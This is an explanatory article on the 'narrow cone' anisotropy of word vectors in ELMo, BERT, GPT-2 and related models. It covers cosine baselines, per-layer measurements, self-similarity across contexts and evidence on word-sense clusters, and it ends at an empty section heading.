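# The narrow-cone finding for contextual embeddings in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2

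## Word vectors, layers and cosine similarity

The narrow-cone finding concerns the vectors that language models use to represent words. A vector here is a list of several hundred numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the angles between these arrows in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. He found that even the arrows of randomly chosen words point in roughly the same direction, as if they all lay in a narrow cone. He mainly wanted to know how much a word's vector changes when the sentence around it changes, which is awkward to measure when all the vectors are already similar.

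### One vector per word

Static embeddings, the older kind of word vector, give each word one vector that stays the same in every sentence. Two of the best-known methods for producing them are GloVe and skip-gram with negative sampling (one of the algorithms in the word2vec software). Both learn from which words occur near each other in a large body of text. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) defines the task behind negative sampling as distinguishing a word that really occurred near a given word from a few words drawn at random. During training, each word has two vectors, a word vector and a context vector. Every update pulls a word vector towards the context vector of a true neighbour and pushes it away from the context vectors of the random words. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, which is why the vectors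 are useful.

A static embedding has to represent every meaning of a word with one vector. The Stanford AI Lab's post on the 2019 paper gives the example of "mouse", which can refer to a rodent or a device but has the same vector whatever the rest of the sentence says. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) showed the effect with "play". The words whose GloVe vectors are nearest to it include "game", "players" and "football", so its vector mostly reflects the sporting sense rather than the theatrical one. With vectors from ELMo, the paper's own model, the nearest neighbour of a sentence about a fielder's spectacular play was another sentence about sport, and that of a sentence about a Broadway play was one about actors.

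### A vector for every occurrence

ELMo produces contextual representations, which means it computes a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, using the whole input or the part before the word. In Ethayarajh's data, the word "dog" appears in a sentence about a panda dog out running and in another that reads "A dog is trying to get bacon off his back". A contextual model gives these two occurrences separate vectors, whereas a static embedding uses one vector for both.

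In fact it has many more than two, because these models consist of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per position and outputs a new one, so a single occurrence of "dog" has a different vector at each layer. Layer 0 is the input layer, where the vectors don't yet reflect context. Each layer has its own vector space, and all the measurements below compare vectors only within one layer of one model.

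ELMo is the shallowest of the three models. Its layer 0 works from spelling alone. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) describes this kind of encoder as turning each character into a small vector, running 2,048 filters over short strings of characters, and compressing the result into a single vector for the word. The next two layers are bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time while keeping a running state. One LSTM runs from left to right and learns to predict the next word, while another runs from right to left and learns to predict the previous one. Each direction yields 512 numbers per word, and ELMo joins the two lists. Half of the vector for "dog" in the bacon sentence therefore depends on "A dog", and the other half on "dog" and everything after it. Including the input layer, ELMo produces three vectors for each word.

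*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the transformer, a network in which each position draws information directly from other positions through a weighted average, called attention. In BERT every position can attend to both sides in every layer, so "bacon" can affect the vector for "dog" from the first layer up. Ordinary next-word prediction would not work as training for such a model, because the next word would already be in the input. Devlin and colleagues therefore hid 15 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained the model to predict them. The base version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Ethayarajh used the "cased" variant, which distinguishes capital letters from lower-case ones.

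Devlin and colleagues form each input vector in BERT by adding a token vector, a position vector and a vector that marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two texts. BERT's layer 0 is therefore not quite a static embedding. "Dog" has different vectors as the second word and as the third, although the neighbouring words have not yet had any effect. Ethayarajh points out that ELMo is the only one of the three models whose input layer does not include position. Layer 0 in BERT and GPT-2 is thus not strictly a "no context" baseline.

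GPT-2 is also a transformer, but each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Its vector for "dog" in the bacon sentence depends only on "A dog", and the first token of an input has the same vector whatever follows. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to the company's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Ethayarajh used a 12-layer version, which has a width of 768 according to MosaicML's documentation. He chose BERT-base because it has the same depth and width.

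### Cosine similarity

To compare two vectors Ethayarajh used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the inner product (multiply the vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up) and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

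The vectors u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) have an inner product of 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The inner product of u and w = (−4, 3) is −12 + 12 = 0, so their cosine is 0 and they are at right angles. Cosine does not depend on length, so (30, 40) has the same cosine with v as (3, 4) has. But it depends strongly on the position of the origin. Adding (10, 10) to both u and w gives (13, 14) and (6, 13), which raises their cosine from 0 to 260/273.5, or 0.95, although the difference between the two vectors is unchanged.

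### Why 0.4 is a large number

Two random vectors in 768 dimensions almost never have a cosine as high as 0.4, though this is common in two dimensions. To see why, suppose the first vector lies along the first coordinate axis, and the second has length 1 and a random direction, with coordinates x₁ to x₇₆₈. The cosine between them is then x₁. Its average is zero, because every direction is as likely as its opposite. The squares of the 768 coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/768. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√768, or about 0.036.

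Roughly 19 in 20 random pairs of vectors will lie within about four degrees of a right angle. For a single pair, a cosine of 0.4 is 11 standard deviations from zero, and one of 0.9 is 25. An average over a thousand independent pairs should differ from zero by only about 0.001. Even in a much smaller space of 64 dimensions, where the standard deviation is 0.125, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) judge a chance alignment very unlikely for certain internal vectors in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for an average cosine of 0.4 or 0.9 between random words in a layer.

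A set of vectors is isotropic if it is spread evenly over all directions, and anisotropic otherwise. If the vectors in a layer were isotropic, the average cosine similarity of random pairs would be 0, and Ethayarajh measured anisotropy as the distance of this average from 0.

Let m be the mean of the vectors after each is scaled to length 1. The expected cosine between two vectors drawn independently is then ‖m‖². An average cosine of 0.4 means that m has length 0.63, and an average of 0.9 means it has length 0.95. A length of 1 would require all the vectors to point the same way. The average therefore measures only how strongly the vectors share a direction. Isotropy implies an average of 0, but a set can have an average of 0 without being isotropic. For example, if half the vectors pointed due north and the other half due south, their average cosine would be 0 although they would be very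 unevenly spread.

### The shared direction in static embeddings

Part of this was known before 2019. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, reported that skip-gram vectors occupy a narrow cone, with the context vectors pointing the opposite way. They trained 50-dimensional vectors on Wikipedia text, sampled 400 words from four frequency bands, and took the inner product of each word's vector with the mean vector. All the inner products were large and positive.

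Mimno and Thompson attribute the cone to the training task. At the start, all inner products are near zero, and the algorithm rates both true neighbours and random words at 0.5. With five random words for each true neighbour, the push away from the random words is five times as strong as the pull towards the neighbour, so the word vectors and context vectors drift into separate regions. Mimno and Thompson varied the number of random words from 1 to 15, with ten new initialisations for each value, and the average inner product with the mean grew as the number rose. GloVe does not use negative sampling, and in the GloVe vectors they trained for comparison, the sign of the inner product depended on word frequency. The cone also seemed fairly harmless. When they subtracted the mean from the skip-gram vectors, the correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on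 one test set and rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on another.

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, examined a wider range of static embeddings. In each set they found a common mean vector whose length was roughly a sixth to a half of the average length of the word vectors. This was also true of GloVe (3.15 against 8.30), so the contrast Mimno and Thompson drew may hold only for vectors like theirs. Mu and Viswanath used published 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for about two million words, whereas the earlier comparison used 50-dimensional vectors for about 70,000 words.

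They also found that subtracting the mean does not make the vectors isotropic, because the vectors still vary mostly along about ten directions out of 300. The strongest of these track how frequent a word is. They therefore subtract the mean and then remove the top few principal components, the directions of greatest variation. As a rule of thumb, they remove one component for every hundred dimensions. They measured isotropy on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing how strongly the vocabulary as a whole leans in different directions. Their method raised the score from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe. Unlike the cosine, this measure depends on the length of the vectors, and GloVe's are about four times as long as word2vec's, which probably accounts for some of GloVe's low starting score.

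The practical gains were uneven. Over seven tests of word similarity, scored as correlation with human ratings times 100, word2vec gained about 1 point on average and GloVe about 2.4, although GloVe fell from 76.96 to 74.36 on the oldest test. The largest improvement came in comparing whole sentences by averaging their word vectors, where GloVe rose from 49.19 to 56.76 and word2vec only from 60.88 to 61.45. Ethayarajh cites this work as evidence that subtracting the mean helps, but the scores come from both steps together. Mean subtraction did little for Mimno and Thompson's skip-gram vectors, so the second step may well account for much of the improvement. Later researchers examined whether the same treatment suits contextual vectors.

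### Sense vectors or context vectors

Ethayarajh asked how much a word's contextual representation depends on its context. A model might effectively keep a small set of vectors for each word, one per sense, and use the context only to choose among them. "Mouse" would then have one vector whenever it meant the rodent and another whenever it meant the computer accessory. Or the model might produce a new vector for each sentence, so that "mouse" would have different vectors in two sentences even if it meant the rodent in both.

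With a fixed stock of sense vectors, two occurrences of "mouse" in the same sense would have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, and a word with a single meaning would score 1 across all its contexts. A trained network is unlikely to fit this pattern exactly, so the practical question is how close to 1 a word's similarity stays as its sentences change. A figure of 0.8 would suggest a fairly stable vector if random words in the same layer averaged 0. If random words also averaged 0.8, it would suggest that occurrences of "mouse" are no more similar to each other than to other words.

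## The average similarity of random words, layer by layer

Ethayarajh estimated how alike random words are in each layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 by averaging the cosine similarity of randomly sampled word occurrences. This average, called the random baseline or B, is the baseline for judging how alike the occurrences of a single word such as "mouse" are in the same layer. When B is high, the word vectors point in similar directions and so form a narrow cone.

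### The 2019 measurement

Ethayarajh used sentences from the SemEval Semantic Textual Similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, competitions in which programs rate how close two sentences are in meaning. He chose them because the same words recur in different sentences. The two "dog" sentences have eight and ten words, so if they are typical, the models had little context for each word. He recorded each word's vector at each layer and left out words that appeared in fewer than five different contexts.

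For a given layer, the baseline is

B = E[cos(f(x), f(y))],

where f(x) is the layer's vector for the word occurrence x, and E stands for the average over random pairs x and y from the set of all occurrences. Ethayarajh estimated it from 1,000 randomly sampled word representations, separately for each layer. The sampling error should be small. Even if single cosines had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of a thousand independent pairs would have a standard error of only about 0.01.

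Every occurrence is equally likely to be drawn, so "the" comes up far more often than "bacon". The formula also allows a pair to be two occurrences of the same word, whereas a footnote in the Stanford AI Lab post describes the pairs as "of different words". The difference hardly matters in practice, because roughly one random pair in a hundred would match in ordinary English, and such pairs could raise B by 0.01 at most.

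In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random words (B) was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed steeply to "almost perfect" in layer 12. B also tended to be higher in the higher layers of BERT and ELMo, although it was much higher in BERT's penultimate layer than in its last. Nearly every later layer had a higher B than the input layer of the same model.

The narrow-cone finding holds for every layer of BERT and GPT-2, and for every layer of ELMo except the input layer, where the average similarity between random words was near 0. According to the paper's abstract and introduction, and the Stanford post, no layer of any of the three models is isotropic, but the paper's results section notes the ELMo exception.

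The exception matters because ELMo's input layer, which doesn't even encode position, is the best "no context" comparison. Because average similarity rises from the input layers to the later ones, Ethayarajh suggested that high anisotropy is inherent to contextualisation, or at least a by-product of it, though he noted that static skip-gram vectors are anisotropic too.

### Values for every layer

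The 2019 paper presents B as curves. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) gives exact numbers for GPT-2 and BERT, using random Wikipedia articles instead of short sentences. Timkey and van Schijndel fed the models 128 tokens at a time, collected vectors for about 85,000 tokens, and averaged the cosines of 500,000 random pairs. They added RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer on more text, and XLNet, a transformer that learns to predict the words of a text in many different orders. Both have the same depth and width as BERT and GPT-2.

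| Layer | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484 | 0.066 | 0.143 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.626 | 0.154 | 0.442 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.612 | 0.224 | 0.627 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 0.234 | 0.659 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 0.283 | 0.666 | 0.169 |
| 5 | 0.517 | 0.360 | 0.672 | 0.177 |
| 6 | 0.485 | 0.382 | 0.679 | 0.514 |
| 7 | 0.466 | 0.342 | 0.705 | 0.563 |
| 8 | 0.461 | 0.326 | 0.690 | 0.826 |
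| 9 | 0.466 | 0.380 | 0.675 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.498 | 0.396 | 0.689 | 0.887 |
| 11 | 0.640 | 0.506 | 0.696 | 0.981 |
| 12 | 0.885 | 0.370 | 0.745 | 0.884 |

For comparison, they measured 0.130 for Word2Vec and 0.104 for GloVe, both with 300 dimensions.

Two features of the 2019 curves reappear here on different text. BERT's B falls from 0.506 in layer 11 to 0.370 in layer 12, and GPT-2's jumps at the very end. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) provide a further check in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*. They formed 1,000 pairs of sentences from film reviews, picked one random token from each sentence, and averaged the cosines. B was generally higher in later layers of both BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa's was above 0.5 in every layer after the first non-input one, which fits the 0.627 in the table. They also summarise the 2019 result as an average "close to 1"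 in all non-input layers, which is a considerable overstatement, since even GPT-2's average was only about 0.6 in most layers.

The table fits less well with the idea that contextualisation itself causes the high average. GPT-2 already has a B of 0.484 in its input layer, before neighbouring words have any effect, and layers 7 to 9 are slightly below that. In XLNet, by contrast, the first three contextual layers have a B of 0.05 or less, lower than either of the static embeddings, although attention has already mixed in information from other words. These results are compatible with the weaker version of Ethayarajh's suggestion, that anisotropy is a frequent by-product of contextualisation, but not with the stronger version, that it is inherent.

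GPT-2's middle layers also differ between the two studies. In the 2019 study, they are roughly level at 0.6. In the 2021 study, B falls steadily from 0.626 in layer 1 to 0.461 in layer 8, about 0.14 below the 2019 value, and then rises again.

### GPT-2's last layer: almost 1 or 0.885

The 2019 paper's best-known description of the average similarity in GPT-2's last layer is the phrase "almost perfect". Timkey and van Schijndel repeat the phrase in their introduction, but their own estimate is 0.885. If "almost perfect" means about 0.99, that average is 0.01 short of a perfect cosine, while their estimate is 0.115 short, more than ten times as much. At most one pair in ten could have a cosine below 0.9 if the average were 0.99, but most pairs could if it were 0.885.

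Sampling error is too small to account for this, but the set-ups differ in several ways that might, including the length of their inputs. The first word makes up a tenth of a ten-word sentence, while the first token makes up less than 1 per cent of a 128-token input. First tokens are unusual in GPT-2. Their average cosine with each other is above 0.99 in layers 2 to 11, according to Timkey and van Schijndel. If one occurrence in ten is a first token, 18 per cent of random pairs combine a first token with a later one, compared with 1.6 per cent in the longer inputs. This could raise or lower B, depending on how similar first tokens are to later ones.

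The choice of words also differs. Ethayarajh sampled words with at least five contexts, while the Wikipedia sample consists of tokens, which include word fragments and punctuation marks. A third possible cause is GPT-2's final normalisation step, which rescales the output of the twelfth layer. Software can return the vectors from before or after this step, and the cosines will generally differ. Neither paper specifies which version it used or varies these factors one at a time, so the cause of the gap remains unknown.

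Differences of this size may be common. Timkey and van Schijndel also report that tokens outside the first position have an average cosine of 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa over layers 2 to 11. The values in the table average 0.528 and 0.676 over the same layers. Leaving out one token in 128 cannot change the average that much, so the two sets of figures probably come from different samples. If so, B can shift by about 0.1 within a single study.

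Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, measured something close to B on another set of Wikipedia texts. They averaged the cosines between all tokens of the same passage, rather than between random tokens of a whole corpus, and defined isotropy as 1 minus this average. The two smallest English GPT-2 models had an isotropy of 0.25 or less, which means an average cosine of at least 0.75. This confirms that the value is high but is compatible with both 0.885 and 0.99. (Most of the other models they tested had much lower averages.)

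It seems safest to treat GPT-2's last layer as having a B somewhere between 0.88 and 1, depending on the text and the procedure.

### XLNet and ELECTRA

Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, plotted the same average for BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and ELECTRA, a transformer that learns to detect which words in a text another network has replaced. For each layer, they sampled 1,000 words from the texts of earlier competitions in telling word senses apart. They included only nouns, verbs and adjectives that occurred in more than one sense, so a high B here cannot be due to punctuation or a few very common function words such as "the" and "of".

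GPT-2 and XLNet had far higher averages than BERT and ELECTRA. XLNet's average rose more steeply from layer to layer than BERT's, which agrees with its rise from 0.037 to 0.981 on Wikipedia text. Bihani and Rayz describe the increase in both models as monotonic, but the two earlier measurements of BERT both fall in the last layer, as does XLNet's B on Wikipedia text.

Bihani and Rayz attribute the difference between the two pairs of models to reading direction. They class GPT-2 and XLNet as "unidirectional" and the other two as bidirectional. RoBERTa doesn't fit this explanation, because it reads in both directions, like BERT, yet on Wikipedia text its B is higher than GPT-2's in every layer from 2 to 11. XLNet doesn't fit neatly either, because over its many prediction orders it learns from words on both sides. The four models also differ in many other respects, so the pattern could easily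 be a coincidence.

When Bihani and Rayz plotted ELECTRA's vectors along the two directions of greatest variation, they saw several dense clumps with space between them. The average similarity of random words was still low, because most random pairs combine words from different clumps. Suppose that a layer's vectors formed ten tight bundles of equal size, each at right angles to all the others. One pair in ten would have a cosine of about 1 and the rest a cosine of about 0, so B would be 0.1, lower than Word2Vec's. The vectors' directions would be extremely uneven, but the vectors would not lie in a single cone.

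### B as the length of a mean

For independent draws, as noted earlier, the expected cosine is the squared length of the mean of the scaled vectors. A finite sample needs only a small correction. Call the n scaled vectors u₁ to uₙ, so that the cosine of any two is simply their inner product. Their mean is m = (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n, and its squared length is

‖m‖² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ · uⱼ.

In n terms of the double sum a vector meets itself, and each of these equals 1. The other n(n − 1) terms pair different vectors. If C is the average cosine of those pairs, then

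‖m‖² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) C.

We can check the formula with the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) from the earlier example. Scaled to length 1, they are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their mean is (0.7, 0.7). The squared length of the mean is 0.98, and the formula also gives ½ + ½ × 0.96 = 0.98. With a thousand vectors, the 1/n terms are close to zero, and the squared length of the mean differs from the average cosine by at most about 0.001. For a large sample, we can therefore take B = ‖m‖².

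A squared length is never negative, so B cannot be meaningfully below 0 in a large sample. Many pairs may have negative cosines, but the other pairs always offset them. The identity also splits each vector, on average, into a common part and an individual part. The scaled vectors all have length 1, and their average squared distance from their mean is 1 − B, so B is the share of squared length that belongs to the common part. This share is 37 per cent in BERT's last layer and 88.5 per cent in GPT-2's. A few coordinates can make up most of the common part, and later work found that they often do in these models.

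Because of the scaling, m differs from the common mean vector, the plain average of the raw vectors, in which long vectors count for more. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses both the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs and the length of the raw mean divided by the average length of the vectors, on models of program code. If all the vectors in a layer had the same length, this ratio would be √B. For a rough comparison, Mu and Viswanath's GloVe figures give a ratio of 0.38. Its square is 0.14, not far from the 0.104 that Timkey and van Schijndel measured on a different set of GloVe vectors.

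Without that division, the length of the raw mean is a poor guide to B. Godey and colleagues used a rank correlation to test whether layers with a longer raw mean also have a higher average cosine, using vectors for the validation part of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The two rose together for most models that work with words or pieces of words, but not for GPT-2, though Godey and colleagues suspect that the rank correlation may not suit that model. The exception does not contradict the identity, because if every vector in a layer is twice as long as in the layer below, the raw mean is also twice as long while the cosines stay the same.

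### How narrow the cone is

The mean direction is the natural axis for the cone. Let a be the vector of length 1 along m. The cosine between a scaled vector u and the axis is u · a. The average of this cosine over all the vectors is m · a, which is the length of m, or √B. A typical angle between a word vector and the axis is therefore arccos √B.

| Vectors | B | Angle from the axis |
|---|---|---|
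| BERT, layer 0 | 0.066 | 75.1° |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 68.9° |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 52.5° |
| GPT-2, layer 8 | 0.461 | 47.2° |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 44.7° |
| GPT-2, layers 2 to 8 in 2019 | about 0.6 | 39° |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 30.3° |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 19.8° |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 7.9° |
| Any layer with B = 0.99 | 0.99 | 5.7° |

Some vectors lie further out than these angles and others closer in, so the angles do not mark the edge of the cone. Using them to describe a model also assumes that its vectors form a single cone, which would be misleading for a model like ELECTRA.

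A cone that opens 52 degrees to each side of its axis is wider than a right angle from edge to edge, so it is hardly narrow in the everyday sense. It can still be called narrow in 768 dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular to each other and a cone of 52.5 degrees contains less than one part in 10⁷⁸ of all directions. By that standard, BERT's input layer is narrow too, since a cone of 75 degrees contains less than a trillionth of all directions. The word is therefore not very useful for telling layers apart, because it applies to a B of 0.066 as well as one of 0.98.

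Researchers still treat high averages as a sign that the vectors have collapsed onto a narrow cone. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026), for example, averages the cosines of 1,000 random token pairs per layer and interprets high values this way.

A more useful threshold is a B of 0.5, or 45 degrees, above which the common part of the vectors is larger than the individual part. On the Wikipedia figures, BERT exceeds it only in layer 11, and barely. RoBERTa exceeds it from layer 2 upwards, XLNet from layer 6, and GPT-2 in layers 1 to 5 and again in the last two. Even when B is above 0.5, the vectors may be about 40 degrees from the axis, so they lean broadly in one direction rather than forming a narrow cone. "Narrow" seems fair for GPT-2's last layer and for XLNet from layer 8 upwards, where the typical angle is 25 degrees or less. It is an exaggeration for every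 layer of BERT, the model that most later studies of the cone examined.

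## Self-similarity: how alike a word's vectors are across contexts

Self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between one word's vectors in the different contexts where it appears. If a word w occurs in n contexts, and v₁ to vₙ are its vectors in some layer, then

SelfSim(w) = (1/(n² − n)) Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(vⱼ, vₖ).

The sum leaves out the cosine of each vector with itself, which is always 1, and counts every other pair twice.

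Suppose "mouse" occurs in three sentences, twice meaning a rodent and once a computer accessory. Let the cosine between the two rodent vectors be 0.8, and the cosine between the accessory vector and each rodent vector be 0.5 (the numbers are made up). The self-similarity is the average over the three pairs, (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.6. If the average cosine between random words in that layer is 0.4, subtracting it gives an adjusted self-similarity of 0.2.

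The average would also be 0.6 if all three cosines were 0.6, but then the vectors wouldn't mark the accessory as different. Much of the dispute about self-similarity arises because a single average can't separate these two cases.

The point holds for larger samples too. Let a be the average cosine of two occurrences with the same sense, and b the average for two occurrences with different senses. Let S be the probability that two randomly chosen occurrences share a sense. Then

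SelfSim = aS + b(1 − S) = a − (a − b)(1 − S).

A word with one sense (S = 1) has self-similarity a. If a model used exactly one vector per sense, a would be 1. A word's senses can form clusters even when a is well below 1, as long as a is clearly larger than b.

### The 2019 results

Ethayarajh averaged the self-similarity of randomly sampled words in each layer and subtracted the layer's random baseline B. An adjusted value of 0 means a word's vectors in different contexts are no more alike than the vectors of random words. ELMo's input layer scored 1.0, as expected, because it uses only a word's spelling and its B is near 0.

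In all three models, the average fell from the lower to the upper layers, a trend the Stanford AI Lab post calls "almost monotonic". GPT-2 had the lowest values. Ethayarajh describes its last layer as "almost maximally context-specific", although B is close to 1 there, so a word's self-similarity can barely exceed it. He compares the trend to image classifiers, whose lower layers detect generic features such as edges and whose upper layers detect features of particular classes. He interprets it as the upper layers of a language model fitting each vector more closely to its context to predict words better.

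For BERT, the steady fall seems to depend on the subtraction. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, used the same formula without subtracting B. They found that self-similarity fell through BERT's earlier layers but rose again near the top, with a peak in layer 11. They attribute the rise to BERT's training task, because the last layers have to recover the identity of the input word to make the prediction. On Wikipedia text B also peaks in layer 11. Occurrences of one word thus become more alike near the top of BERT, but so do random words. (Cosines in these layers also depend heavily on a few coordinates, which may affect both averages.)

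### The stopword argument

Stopwords, which are very common words, had some of the lowest self-similarity. In ELMo, "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to" had the lowest averages across layers. The adjustment cannot have caused this, since it subtracts the same B from every word's value in a layer.

Ethayarajh draws a broad conclusion from the stopwords, in four steps:

1. Stopwords do not have many senses.
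2. Their vectors vary more than those of most other words.
3. So the variety of a word's contexts, rather than its number of senses, drives the variation in its vectors.
4. So the models do not assign each word one of a finite number of sense vectors. If they did, words with few senses would not vary so much.

The first premise is doubtful for three of the five words. "Of" has different functions in "a cup of tea", "the capital of France" and "died of cold". "To" can mark a direction or an infinitive, and "'s" can mark a possessor or stand for "is". A 2018 paper by Schneider and colleagues, which *BERT Has Uncommon Sense* (2021) cites, is about disambiguating English prepositions and possessives. "The" and "and" are better examples of words with few senses, and the argument could rest on those two alone.

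The second premise is a measurement, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. "The" can precede almost any noun, in almost any part of a sentence, so its contexts are among the most varied of any word.

The third step doesn't follow from the premises. If "the" has one sense and its vectors still vary a great deal, then a word's vectors can vary without it having several senses. But having several senses could still increase the variation. In the formula above, "the" only provides information about a, so testing whether a and b differ requires words with several senses, such as "mouse".

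The fourth step is sound if "sense vectors" means exactly one fixed vector per sense. That would require a = 1. A word with one sense and low self-similarity rules this out, though any difference between the word's vectors would be enough. The Stanford AI Lab post states this narrower conclusion, that the models are "not simply assigning one representation per word sense".

A word's vectors may form one cluster per sense and still vary within each cluster. Suppose "the" has one sense and a self-similarity of 0.5, while "bank" has two equally common senses, with an average similarity of 0.8 within a sense and 0.5 between senses. The self-similarity of "bank" is then 0.65, so its vectors vary less overall than those of "the" even though they form two clusters. High variation in stopwords is therefore compatible with sense clusters in other words, and even in the stopwords themselves.

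### Similarity and the number of senses

Garí Soler and Apidianaki tested directly whether self-similarity depends on senses. They took sentences from SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators labelled words with senses from the dictionary database WordNet. They chose 418 words with one sense and 418 with several. Each word with one sense had a set of ten sentences, and each word with several senses had three such sets: one in which the word always had the same sense, one drawn at random, and a balanced one that spread the sentences over as many senses as possible. On average, the most frequent sense made up 71 per cent of the random sets and 47 per cent of the balanced ones.

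In every layer of BERT, words with one sense had the highest average self-similarity. Among words with several senses, self-similarity was highest in the same-sense sets, lower in the random sets and lowest in the balanced sets. The three kinds of set contain the same words, so differences in frequency or part of speech cannot explain the order. The natural explanation is that occurrences with different senses are less alike than occurrences with the same sense. This is strong evidence against the third step of the stopword argument, at least if that step is meant to apply to all words.

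Another comparison partly supports Ethayarajh. Words with several senses, such as "room", had lower self-similarity than words with only one, such as "hotel", even when all ten sentences used the word in the same sense (for example, "room" as part of a building). A mix of senses in the sentences therefore cannot explain the gap. Garí Soler and Apidianaki conclude that BERT learned during training which words have several meanings, and that its vectors reflect this whatever the sentence. A simpler possibility is that words like "room" appear in more varied contexts even when they keep the same sense.

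Frequency complicates the comparison because the words with one sense were much rarer than the others, and self-similarity in BERT also varied with frequency, especially in the last layers. Garí Soler and Apidianaki sorted the words with several senses into three bands (two or three senses, four to six, and more than six) and balanced the bands for frequency. They did the same for part of speech. Words with more senses still had lower self-similarity, and the differences were smaller than before but remained significant in most layers of English BERT. In ELMo, the differences between the three bands were no longer significant.

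They also trained simple classifiers to predict from BERT's cosines whether a word had one sense or several. The best was right for 79 per cent of the 126 test words, only two or three words more than a classifier given just the word's frequency, which reached 77 per cent. The cosines were more useful for sorting words into four groups by number of senses, where self-similarity was right for 49 per cent, frequency for 41 per cent and guessing for 25 per cent. BERT's self-similarity seems to carry some information about the number of senses beyond frequency, but not much. The words were all nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so the results do not extend to words like "the" or "and".

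### Clusters with variation inside them

If a word's vectors cluster by sense, an occurrence with an unknown sense should usually lie close to occurrences with the same sense. Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*. For each test occurrence, they found the labelled occurrence of the same word with the highest cosine similarity and copied its sense. The table gives the F1 scores (a measure of accuracy, out of 100) on two standard tests, next to the scores from always choosing the most frequent sense.

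| Method | SensEval-2 | SensEval-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent sense | 54.79 | 58.95 |
| Nearest neighbour, ELMo | 67.57 | 70.70 |
| Nearest neighbour, BERT | 76.10 | 78.62 |

Wiedemann and colleagues also plotted the vectors of "bank" in two dimensions. Some of its senses formed clearly separate clusters in BERT but were only slightly separated in ELMo. They conclude in the abstract that ELMo does not seem to place senses in distinct regions. That looks too strong, because nearest-neighbour classification with ELMo's vectors scored about 12 points higher on both tests than always choosing the most frequent sense.

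The method did much worse when the labelled sentences came from different kinds of text than the test sentences. On one such test BERT scored 59.82, against 48.44 for always choosing the most frequent sense. Wiedemann and colleagues explain that the similarity of two vectors depends on the structure of their sentences as well as the meaning. With few labelled examples, the nearest neighbour may match in structure but have the wrong sense. They also note that the vectors of a sense do not form neat spheres. Both observations are consistent with clusters existing while a is well below 1.

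In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Coenen, Reif and colleagues plotted the vectors of "die" from Wikipedia sentences and saw three well-separated clusters, each for a different meaning. Within one cluster, the vectors were roughly ordered by how many people died. The variation within a sense may therefore carry shades of meaning that a dictionary doesn't list.

Plots of this kind can make clusters look cleaner than they are, so the accompanying test is more informative. Coenen and colleagues averaged the vectors of each sense and assigned every test occurrence to the nearest average. This gave an F1 score of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense and 70.1 for an earlier, similar test with ELMo. Accuracy rose with every layer of BERT. The layers with the lowest adjusted self-similarity therefore separate senses best, which is the opposite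 of what one would expect if their vectors were merely more scattered.

How clearly the senses separate depends on the word. The stone and music senses of "rock" are easy to tell apart, but "book" as an object and "book" as its content are not. Garí Soler and Apidianaki measured how cleanly BERT's vectors for 56 words fell into clusters and how well human judges agreed about which uses were similar. The rank correlation between the two was 0.69 in the best layer. This figure is favourable because they also tried other layers and measures, but it suggests that the clusters are not just a product of the clustering method.

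A word's vectors can form clusters even when its self-similarity is very low. In *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, Haket and Daniels (2024) used a larger version of BERT to measure 24 words in recordings of everyday British conversation. "Duty" had the lowest adjusted self-similarity, at 0.17. When they reduced its vectors to a few principal components and grouped them, the average cosine was 0.87 within groups and 0.39 between groups. These two averages can't be compared directly with 0.17, because the reduction discards much of the variation within each group. The groups also may not correspond to dictionary senses.

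### Meaning, neighbours and position

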